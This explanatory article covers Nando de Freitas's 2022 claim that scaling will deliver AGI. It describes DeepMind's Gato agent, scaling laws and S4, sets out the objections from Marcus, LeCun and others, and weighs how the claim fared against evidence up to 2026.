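# Nando de Freitas's claim that "the game is over" and scaling will reach AGI

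## De Freitas and the Gato system, up to May 2022

Nando de Freitas is a machine learning researcher, best known outside the field for a claim he made on Twitter on 14 May 2022, when he was a research director at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. He wrote that artificial general intelligence was now all about scale, and that "The Game is Over!" Two days earlier, DeepMind had published Gato, a single neural network that played Atari games, captioned images, held limited conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. De Freitas was a senior author of the Gato paper, and his claim relied heavily on it.

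De Freitas came to AI through control engineering. In a 2025 Microsoft AI interview, *Nando de Freitas*, he recalls training neural networks to diagnose faults in the control valves of mines for his final-year project at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. His Cambridge doctorate, completed in 2000, was on Bayesian methods for neural networks, which assign probabilities to a network's internal settings to estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. According to the University of Oxford's *Nando de Freitas* page, he was also a postdoc at Berkeley in the group of Stuart Russell, who later became a prominent voice on the risks of AI. He became a professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2001 and at Oxford in 2013, according to *Nando de Freitas*, a biography from the Latin American AI organisation Khipu. DeepMind recruited him in 2014 along with the other founders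 of Dark Blue Labs, a start-up working on language, and Oxford announced that he would divide his time between the university and DeepMind. In 2016, while still at Oxford, he published a paper with Scott Reed, later Gato's lead author, on a network that learns to run small programs by calling other programs. He moved to DeepMind full-time in 2017.

### AGI, transformers and scaling laws

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable and wide-ranging as a human across intellectual tasks, but people disagree on the exact test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via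 Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not very general, and that the word "cognitive" leaves out physical skills such as walking. The second objection is relevant to Gato because much of what it did was move bodies, most of them simulated.

Gato, like most language models, is a transformer, a neural network design that takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token might be a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a joystick move. The context window is the number of tokens the network can take into account at once. Gato's training data came largely from systems that had instead been trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

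Scaling means improving a model by raising its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), its training data and the computation that goes into training. Confidence in scaling rests on a regularity. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as all three grow, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered within a wide range. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Following *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, its basic form is

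L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−α)

Here L is the error on text outside the training set, and C is model size, data or compute. L∞ is a floor that scaling cannot get below, a is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks. In many language experiments α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. So a scaling law gives developers reason to expect that further scaling will help but be expensive. The slope also differs between regimes, so the law is a local fit to data rather than a theorem. It predicts average error, but not the error at which a model will be able to prove a theorem or tidy a kitchen.

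### How Gato works

Kaplan and colleagues had studied text. Gato's designers wanted the same machinery to cover action too, and they got there by writing everything an agent takes in or does as tokens in one sequence. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the technical paper, gives the recipe:

- Text goes through a standard splitter with a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, each with its own number.
- For images, the designers cut the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, ordered left to right and top to bottom. A small image network turns each square into a vector that takes up one place in the sequence.
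- A button press on an Atari controller is already a whole number and needs little further treatment.
- Joint torques, the turning forces of a robot's motors, are continuous. Each value goes onto a scale from −1 to 1, with finer resolution for small values, and then into one of 1,024 bins. The bin number, shifted past the end of the text vocabulary, becomes the token.

The tokens are then arranged in time order. Each step of a game or a robot episode consists of the observations, a separator and the action. Atari play and English text end up in the same format, and one network with one set of weights processes both. No label identifies the task, so the network has to infer from the context whether the next token should be part of a word, a torque or a button press.

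Training follows the pattern of a language model with one change. At each position l the network assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, and the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

−Σ m(l) · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the positions in the sequence. If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The factor m(l) is a mask, equal to 1 where the token is text or an agent's action and 0 where it is an image patch or a sensor reading. Mistakes about words and actions therefore count, and mistakes about observations do not. Gato learned what an expert would do next when faced with a given screen. It had no training signal for predicting what the screen would show afterwards.

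Most of those expert actions came from specialist agents, each of which had learned a single task by reinforcement learning. The team recorded the specialists, kept the episodes that reached at least 80% of expert level, and trained Gato to copy them. Gato did not learn by trial and error, so something else had to solve nearly every control task before Gato could learn it. The team saw no reason in principle why a later version could not learn by trial and error.

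Control data of this kind made up about 85% of the training mix. The rest was text and images, with plain text under 7%. Training took about four days and a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of roughly 520 billion tokens. The network has 1.2 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had nearly 150 times as many. The team kept Gato small so that it could run fast enough to control a real robot.

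An operator normally sets Gato a control task by starting the sequence with part of a successful demonstration. A quarter of the training sequences began with such a prompt, so the network was trained to use one. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the post that announced the system, describes the loop that follows. Software converts the environment's first observation to tokens and adds them to the sequence. Gato then produces an action one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Software decodes the complete action and sends it to the game or robot, and the environment moves on one step and returns a new observation.

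All of this has to fit into a context window of 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room. The block-stacking robot, for example, has two cameras, each of which delivers an image of 128 × 128 pixels. Each image is divided into 64 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the two images use 128 tokens at every step. Eight steps of images alone would fill the window, and the joint readings and actions also need space, so fewer than eight steps fit. At 20 steps a second, the window covers less than 0.4 seconds of a 20-second episode. On the physical robot, the team cut the context further, to a single step.

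A prompt that short can indicate which task to do, but it is hardly enough for Gato to learn a new one. The team ideally wanted an agent that could learn new tasks from demonstrations in its context. Hardware memory limits ruled that out, so they instead fine-tuned Gato for new tasks, training the network's weights further on a small set of examples.

### What Gato could do

Gato was trained on 604 tasks, many of them similar. Of these, 254 were levels in DeepMind Lab, a simulator of three-dimensional rooms and mazes, and another 110 were versions of a single suite of physics exercises. For control tasks, the team scored Gato on a scale where 0 was random behaviour and 100 was the performance of the specialist whose recordings it had copied. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks, though the specialists generally scored higher. In Atari, it matched or beat the average human score on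 23 of the 51 standard games and more than doubled it on 11.

In a side experiment, the team trained another network of the same size on Atari alone, and the result is more revealing than any of these totals. That network beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. In the remaining seven games, the specialist recordings were themselves below human level, so the Atari-only network did about as well as copying could be expected to do. The comparison isn't clean, because the Atari-only network had far more practice at Atari, but spreading 1.2 billion parameters over all the tasks seems to have noticeably hurt Gato's performance. The team took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not train one to check.

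These results also show little sign that learning many tasks made Gato better at each of them. The robot arm results are perhaps the best evidence for such a benefit. Gato successfully stacked objects with shapes not seen in training in 50.2% of attempts on average, against 49% for an earlier system that only stacked objects. It is an achievement for a network that also plays Atari to match a dedicated system, though half the attempts still failed. Gato was weaker at conversation. According to the paper, its replies were often superficial or false, and in one printed exchange it named Marseille as the capital of France.

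### The scaling experiment and the held-out tasks

The experiment that matters for the later argument tested the effect of model size. The team trained three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and compared their average scores on the training tasks. After the same number of training tokens, the larger versions scored clearly higher.

This is evidence that scale helped over a fifteenfold range. But three points are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the range is tiny next to the seven orders of magnitude in the language work. The comparison also covers only tasks that Gato had trained on, so a rising average could come from copying the specialists more faithfully rather than from an improved ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

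To test Gato on unfamiliar tasks, the team held four tasks out of training and then fine-tuned the model on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save compute. For each task, they compared a network pretrained on all the remaining data with one pretrained only on data from the same domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one trained from scratch.

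The results were mixed. On swinging up a pole attached to a cart, and on a simulated assembly task for a robot arm, pretraining on all the data worked best, and pretraining on data from the same domain came second. Pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made performance on the assembly task worse. On a DeepMind Lab task about collecting apples, pretraining on other DeepMind Lab levels was enough to approach the maximum reward of 19, so adding data from other environments had no visible benefit. Pretraining on text and images alone did help on this task, possibly because the simulator's scenes look fairly natural.

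On the fourth task, the Atari game Boxing, pretraining did not help, and the network trained from scratch seemed to do better than every pretrained version. The team suggested that Boxing's screen looks too unlike the rest of the data for anything to carry over. That may well be right, but the result is awkward for a generalist, whose appeal is that experience with some tasks should help with others.

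Fine-tuning on the robot went much better. All of Gato's pretraining data for block stacking showed a red object going on top of a blue one. The team collected 500 demonstrations, less than three hours of data, in which a person steered the real arm to put blue on green. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned blue-on-green from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. In a separate test with new object shapes, Gato matched the expert's success rate after only 10 demonstration episodes and passed it somewhere between 100 and 1,000. When the team repeated that test in simulation with the smaller versions, the larger networks generally needed fewer episodes to adapt, and the 79-million-parameter one clearly did worst. This result comes closest in the paper to showing that size helps with new tasks as well as old ones, though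 the new tasks closely resembled the old.

*A Generalist Agent* draws a fairly cautious conclusion. It hypothesizes that scaling data, compute and parameters, while continually broadening the range of training tasks, can produce an agent that is capable at many of them, and that this agent will need little extra data to learn more. It predicts that performance will rise with scale on every task, including dialogue, and anticipates a useful general-purpose agent. It sets no date and does not claim that such an agent would match a human at everything. It gives the breadth of the data as much weight as the size of the network, and expects better hardware and network designs to let larger models control robots in real time. De Freitas's thread two days later was much less cautious.

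## The Twitter thread of May 2022 and the objections to it

De Freitas wrote the thread in reply to an opinion column by Tristan Greene, an editor at the technology news site The Next Web. The column, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*, was published on 13 May 2022. Greene admired Gato's engineering but thought that it, like GPT-3, was a dead end for AGI. He wrote that DeepMind had worked on AGI for over a decade and OpenAI since 2015, and that neither had built a system that could learn new things without training. He doubted AGI would arrive in our lifetimes.

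De Freitas linked to the column the next day and answered, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He then listed the work that remained. Greene later reprinted the thread in The Next Web with a reply.

Some headlines attributed de Freitas's opinion to DeepMind or Google. The Independent ran Cuthbertson's *'The Game is Over'* (2022) under a headline stating that DeepMind "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI", and Futurism titled Al-Sibai's article *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. De Freitas had presented the opinion as his own, and DeepMind's paper on Gato makes no such claim. Two of his co-authors also didn't endorse it when MIT Technology Review, in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022), asked them whether Gato was heading toward AGI. Jackie Kay compared such forecasts to predicting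 the stock market. Scott Reed called the question very hard and hoped that "we get there someday".

De Freitas was more measured in a reply to Alex Dimakis, a machine learning researcher. Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person must be unable to tell the machine from a human, and de Freitas answered, "Far still." Cuthbertson included the exchange in his article, well below the headline. The thread also gives no date for AGI, so "the game is over" makes most sense as a claim that researchers knew how to reach AGI, rather than that they were close to it.

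### What de Freitas asserted

De Freitas listed eight items of remaining work, followed by an ellipsis. Models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient with compute and faster at sampling (producing output). They also needed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output, such as sound) and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The last item, "on/offline", probably refers to learning both from a system's own new attempts and from recordings.

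Much of de Freitas's list matches Gato's shortcomings: its small size, short context window and purely offline training. Safety is the exception, and he did not explain in the thread what it would involve.

The second tweet contains the central claim: "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." De Freitas then wrote that the field needed research such as "S4 for greater memory" but not "philosophy about symbols".

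S4 is a network design from Stanford, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. It addresses a cost built into transformers. A transformer compares each token directly with the others in its window, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, and a window 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many. S4 instead carries forward a summary of the past, called the state, which stays the same size however long the sequence gets. In simplified form, each step is

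xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ

where uₖ is the input at step k, xₖ is the state and yₖ is the output. The matrices A, B and C come from training. A determines how much of the old state survives, and with a poor choice the influence of early inputs fades away or blows up exponentially. Gu and colleagues therefore started from a special matrix, which earlier work had derived so that the state would retain a compressed history of everything seen so far. In one earlier experiment, replacing a random A with this matrix raised accuracy on a standard image test from 60% to 98%.

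Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

yₖ = CB uₖ + CAB uₖ₋₁ + CA²B uₖ₋₂ + …

Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, and the weight on an input depends only on how long ago it arrived. Standard fast algorithms can compute these sums for a whole sequence at once, which suits training. The weights were hard to compute because they involve thousands of successive powers of A. S4's main contribution was a way of rewriting A that greatly reduces this work, so that the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the sequence's length. To generate output, the network returns to the step-by-step form and needs only its current state.

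Gu and colleagues tested S4 on Path-X, a task in which the network reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels and must judge whether a path connects two points. S4 was right 88% of the time, while every earlier model had done no better than chance. It also generated text and images 60 times faster than a standard transformer, but was slightly worse at predicting text. Handling longer sequences would have helped Gato, but the block-stacking task uses 128 image tokens at every step, so a window of 16,384 tokens would cover at most 6.4 seconds of a 20-second episode.

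De Freitas wrote that symbols are "tools in the world" and that big networks "have no issue creating them and manipulating them". He was rejecting the view that AI needs built-in machinery for symbol manipulation, meaning reasoning by explicit rules over discrete symbols, as in algebra or a computer program. If he is right, a large enough network learns algebra the same way it learns anything else in its data.

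In the remaining tweets, de Freitas credited other people. He wrote that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", and added a cat emoji (*gato* is Spanish for cat), but didn't say what Sutskever was right about. He wrote that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was right too, except that the lesson "ain't bitter but rather sweet". De Freitas said he had learned it a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher.

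In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The lesson is bitter for researchers whose expertise turns out not to matter. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, and Sutton found similar patterns in speech recognition and computer vision. Human knowledge helps at first, but progress levels off, and a simpler method overtakes the knowledge-based one as computation gets cheaper.

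Sutton's essay supports de Freitas's view on symbols better than his claim about AGI. Sutton named two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and Gato's training used only learning. He wrote about which kinds of method succeed and never claimed that the field already had the right ones, so someone could accept the whole essay and still think that transformers lack something important.

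### Two readings of the claim

On the narrow reading of the thread, de Freitas was claiming that larger versions of 2022's models, with more data, are enough for AGI. The phrases "It's all about scale now" and "The Game is Over!" support this reading, as does the word "bigger" coming first in his list. Greene read the thread this way and called the phrase about scale pretty hard to misinterpret.

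On the broad reading, de Freitas means that AGI will follow from solving the engineering problems on the list, with no separate theory of symbols. The evidence for this reading is the list itself, the statement that research on these problems "is needed", and above all S4. S4 was the only research he singled out as an example, and it is a different network design from the transformer, which would be an odd choice if he thought existing designs only needed to grow.

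The broad reading fits the full text better and is also much harder to prove wrong. "Smarter memory" and "innovative data" could cover many inventions, and the list is open-ended, so a supporter could count almost any advance in neural networks as the solution to a scaling challenge. The broad reading does exclude an AGI that depends on hand-built symbolic machinery, or on some idea about minds that nobody would describe as engineering. Several of the objections are much stronger against the narrow reading than against the broad one.

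### Was Gato general at all?

Greene objected that Gato was a bundle of narrow skills, like a games console that stores 600 games, whereas AGI would be more like one game that people can play in 600 ways. He also quoted Mike Cook, of the research collective Knives and Paintbrushes, who said that writing text and moving a robot seem very different to us, but that handling both isn't so different from GPT-3 distinguishing English from Python code. Cook added that Gato couldn't easily learn to make a cup of tea, though an onlooker might think it could.

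The console comparison can be tested, because a console's stored games don't help it play a new one. On this point Greene was partly wrong. Pretraining had made Gato far better at stacking blue objects on green ones, although it didn't help with the Atari game Boxing. His demand for learning without training also has a partial answer. GPT-3 could already learn some simple tasks from a few examples in its prompt, but Gato's context window was too short for the team to test this properly. Gato's failing would then be one of memory, which was on de Freitas's list. Greene (2022) wasn't persuaded. In an essay for Undark on 2 June, he called for an entirely new conceptual approach and guessed that AGI would come in the early-to-mid 2100s.

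Oliver Sourbut made a more technical version of the objection in *Gato's Generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong that he openly wrote as devil's advocate. He argued that pretraining on closely related tasks speeds up learning, that unrelated tasks add nothing or do harm, and that Gato was therefore multi-purpose but no more general than the specialists it had copied. He guessed that the network learned to recognise which domain it was in and then mostly switched between separately memorised skills. He also found its Atari play unimpressive for its size. DeepMind's DQN system had learned Atari games without demonstrations in 2013, using a separate network for each game, each with about a thousandth of Gato's parameters.

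Someone with a new robot task could skip Gato and fine-tune the specialist for the most similar task instead. The Gato team had plenty of specialists but did not report how they would have done on the four held-out tasks, which leaves a gap in the evidence. On two of those tasks, pretraining on everything had beaten pretraining on the same domain alone, which counts against the claim that unrelated data never helps. Also, a suitable specialist may not exist, whereas a network like Gato can learn from any recording of good behaviour, including a person's. Four tasks are too few to settle much, and Sourbut said that success on tasks truly unlike the training data would substantially change his mind.

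Jacob Andreas of MIT raised a different limitation in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*. He said bigger models would still lack lifelong learning, the ability to learn something once, grasp its implications and use it in every later decision. Gato's weights stayed fixed after training, and adding parameters would not change that. De Freitas could reply that online learning was on his list, but listing it did not provide a method for achieving it.

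Murray Shanahan, a scientist at DeepMind, made the most careful objection. "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," he wrote (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind: Is "Gato" a precursor for general artificial intelligence?*). But he saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation, and he was glad that DeepMind was working in several directions. His judgement of Gato seems right, since the team's main scaling result covered only familiar tasks. The best reply is that the main evidence came from language models, which had been improving with scale for years, and Gato suggested that the same approach could be extended to action.

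### LeCun's missing concepts

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, joined the debate on 17 May with a post that Choe (2022) reproduces in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*. LeCun rejected the term AGI, since even humans are specialised, and preferred "human-level AI". Scaling was necessary for reaching it, he wrote, but not sufficient. Some of the missing concepts might be around the corner, but nobody knew how many there were, so nobody could predict how long it would take. He wanted machines that could

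- learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do;
- predict how their own actions can influence it;
- form layers of abstract representations that allow long-term prediction;
- cope with a world that is only partly predictable;
- foresee the effects of a series of actions, so as to reason and plan;
- plan hierarchically, breaking a complex task into subtasks.

LeCun wanted all this to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the standard way of training a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its error. He was therefore not calling for explicit symbol manipulation, which he listed as one camp's view among several.

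Gato illustrates LeCun's first two points well because it was never trained to predict its next observation. But that omission looks fixable. *A Generalist Agent* mentions predicting images as possible future work, and a defender of the broad reading would call that a better use of data. Planning and abstraction are harder cases. Gato's results can't show whether they will emerge in larger networks that learn to predict the world, which would make de Freitas right, or whether each needs its own invention, which would make LeCun right.

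### Marcus, Alexander and the argument from errors

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, published the fullest attack, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, on the day of the thread. He called the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but conceded that the name was not entirely fair, because de Freitas "knows full well" that making models bigger is not enough. He objected that the rest of de Freitas's list consisted mainly of technical tools for handling bigger data sets and, except perhaps for "smarter memory", included nothing from psychology, linguistics or philosophy.

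Marcus's main evidence was a type of error that, he argued, critics had documented since 1988 and billions of dollars had not removed. At the time, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut riding a horse but stumbled over "a red cube on top of a blue cube". That phrase contains the same words as "a blue cube on top of a red cube" in a different order, so a system that has learned which things tend to appear together will draw two cubes but may well stack them wrongly. Marcus found similar failures in Gato. His Scientific American article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* describes Gato's top three captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. One was correct, and the other two included players who were not in the picture.

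Marcus thought this also answered de Freitas's point about symbols, since a network that fails at "red cube on blue cube" can hardly be said to manipulate symbols without difficulty. He noted that an older OpenAI model did better on the same prompt. This helps his case because it shows that newer models were not reliably better, but it also helps de Freitas, since the older model came closer to getting the prompt right without symbolic machinery.

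Marcus also thought that Sutton was almost right about the past, but that it was "sheer inductive folly" to suppose that success on a few problems guarantees success on all of them. Henney (2022) made a similar case in *Scaling False Peaks*, using the image of a climber who mistakes a lower peak for the summit. He argued that growth usually forces a change of organisation, and that nobody builds Amazon by adding spreadsheets to a small business. He also pointed to how little data people need. A child hears roughly ten million words before starting to talk, while GPT-3's training drew on 45 terabytes of text.

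The best reply to Marcus came from Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who was responding to Marcus's criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3 rather than defending de Freitas. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. By this estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander could not see how anyone could conclude from this that a still larger system would fail. He also put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Young children make silly mistakes too, and nobody infers that they lack a component that adults have. Perhaps enough pattern-matching becomes an ability to model the world.

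This is a good answer to the argument from errors, because a failure at one size is weak evidence about a size 1,000 times larger. It does not establish that scaling will work, and Alexander did not claim that it did. He described himself as close to 50-50. He gave a 40% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would involve no further paradigm shift beyond basics such as sensors, actuators and larger attention windows, which is close to what de Freitas was asserting. He gave a 66% chance that it would not use the kind of symbolic systems Marcus favoured. So Marcus's most effective critic leaned towards de Freitas's view on symbols, but thought he was more likely wrong than right that no paradigm shift was needed.

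Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, replied that he had offered the errors as evidence, never as proof. He put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it would need symbol manipulation as one component at 80%. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

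Part of the dispute is about what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus would count a language model that was one component of a larger system and could write symbolic statements to a memory and read them back. De Freitas listed "smarter memory" among the challenges of scaling. If such a system worked, both men could reasonably claim to have been right.

Later in 2022 Marcus wrote that he had pointed out many problems with de Freitas's claim and that de Freitas had never replied. By then people were calling the position "scaling maximalism", and Marcus set out three ways it might fail: the world might run out of data, it might run out of computing power, or performance on some important tasks might not improve with scale. His example of the third was a test of implied meaning, such as understanding that "I wore gloves" means no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored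 80.6%, and for most models extra size made little difference.

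## How the claim has fared, 2023 to December 2026

In his late-2022 post on how scaling might fail, Marcus reported an estimate, from a manuscript he was helping to write, that scaling models up to handle BIG-bench would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used that year. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, was then a leading test. Models needed far less electricity than that. By February 2025, they had near-perfect scores on many of the tasks, and researchers at Google DeepMind published a more difficult replacement, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. Developers had enlarged their models in the meantime, but they had also changed how they built and trained them.

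That mixture makes de Freitas's claim hard to judge. AI improved enormously after 2022, but the narrow reading holds only if model size and data caused most of that improvement. The broad reading is consistent with almost any improvement in neural networks.

### Size

The best public evidence on size concerns pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), presents the company's record of how well its models predict unseen text after this stage alone. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token, and lower is better. Gato was trained to reduce the same kind of loss.

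overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, the typical chance given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

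If methods stay the same, a scaling law would predict a slowdown instead. When compute grows by the same factor every year, the error above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop gets smaller. To make the error fall faster, a developer must either increase compute much faster than before or change the law's constants with better methods or data.

With an exponent α of 0.05, a starting error of 0.9 and a floor of zero, a fall of 0.022 needs roughly 1.6 times the compute, and a fall of 0.156 needs about 45 times. With a floor of 0.4, the second figure rises to about 1,800. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so better methods probably account for much of the jump. That conclusion depends on the exponent, which OpenAI hasn't published. Doubling it would cut the 45 to about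 7.

The drop may also have a fairly mundane explanation. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of spare compute to use. If so, the drop is a one-off catch-up in both size and method. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably to settle the question.

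The measurement has problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokens cover more text on average, so they are harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress between 2023 and 2025 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the whole acceleration is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and a tokenizer change in 2024 is a poor explanation for an acceleration in 2026.

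Pretraining could clearly still produce gains, which supports de Freitas's claim on either reading. It supports the narrow reading less if OpenAI needed new methods to achieve those gains.

### Efficiency

De Freitas also asked for models that used compute more efficiently. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the contribution of better methods. Using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster fall, of 16- to 60-fold a year, in the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability. Ho and colleagues measured only text prediction, while the MIRI estimate uses scores on a broad index of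 capabilities, so it also counts improvements in later training.

None of this would be expected on the narrow reading, since a larger copy of a 2022 model takes more compute to train. But method and size are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many better methods help only at large scale. In his made-up example, a design that splits the network into specialised parts saves about 10% in a small training run but gives a fourfold gain in one 100,000 times larger. A developer who never scaled up would have little reason to adopt that design.

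### Learning from attempts

Two of the vaguest items on the list, "INNOVATIVE DATA" and "on/offline", mattered most between 2023 and 2025. Gato had learned only by copying recordings. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also learn from their own attempts.

Developers start from a pretrained language model and give it problems that software can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programs with tests. The model tries each problem several times. In simplified form, training then moves the weights in the direction

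Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where x is the problem, yᵢ is the i-th attempt, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Nobody has to supply the reasoning, because the model drifts towards whatever steps tend to end in correct answers.

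OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described reasoning models built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training that rewarded only correct answers and a required format raised one model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows the wider effect. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a similar acceleration in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no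 acceleration.

This period is the strongest evidence against the narrow reading. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later training. Capabilities improved faster even though the quantity that scaling laws describe hardly moved. Models with downloadable weights show the same pattern more mildly. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, with pretraining quality held constant, these models still improve about half as fast as the best of them do overall (plausible range 35% to 75%).

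The speedup also seems to have happened only once at each company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and was steady before and after. We would expect this pattern if both companies had adopted the same invention at different times.

People disagree about whether reasoning training counts as scaling. When OpenAI launched o1, it reported that accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking, so there was something new to scale. The approach also fits Sutton's emphasis on search and learning. But researchers had to change what the model was trained for, not just make GPT-3 larger, so the approach fits only the broad reading of de Freitas's claim. The new training also eased Marcus's worry about running out of data, though only for problems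 whose answers can be checked.

### Memory

Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, had a context window of up to a million tokens, nearly a thousand times Gato's. A window that size would have held about six and a half minutes of images from Gato's block-stacking robot.

Gemini 1.5 was still a transformer. S4, the one piece of research that de Freitas singled out, did not replace transformers, but models derived from it came into use alongside them. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023. S4 treats every input in the same way, whereas Mamba adjusts what it writes into its state, and how quickly the old contents fade, for each token. A state of fixed size must still discard detail, so such networks tend to be worse than transformers at retrieving an exact phrase from much earlier in the text. Developers therefore began combining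 the two designs. Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in March 2024, has one transformer-style attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

De Freitas was right that memory was an engineering problem with several workable solutions. Andreas's objection about lifelong learning has held up better. A model can process a million tokens and save notes to files, but its weights normally stay fixed during use, so they do not incorporate anything from the session.

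### Robots and other modalities

Later generalist agents reversed Gato's approach, which used far more control data than text. In July 2023 Google DeepMind announced RT-2, which began as a large model trained on web text and images and then learned robot actions. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-2 was also over a thousand times larger, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from web knowledge and how much from size.

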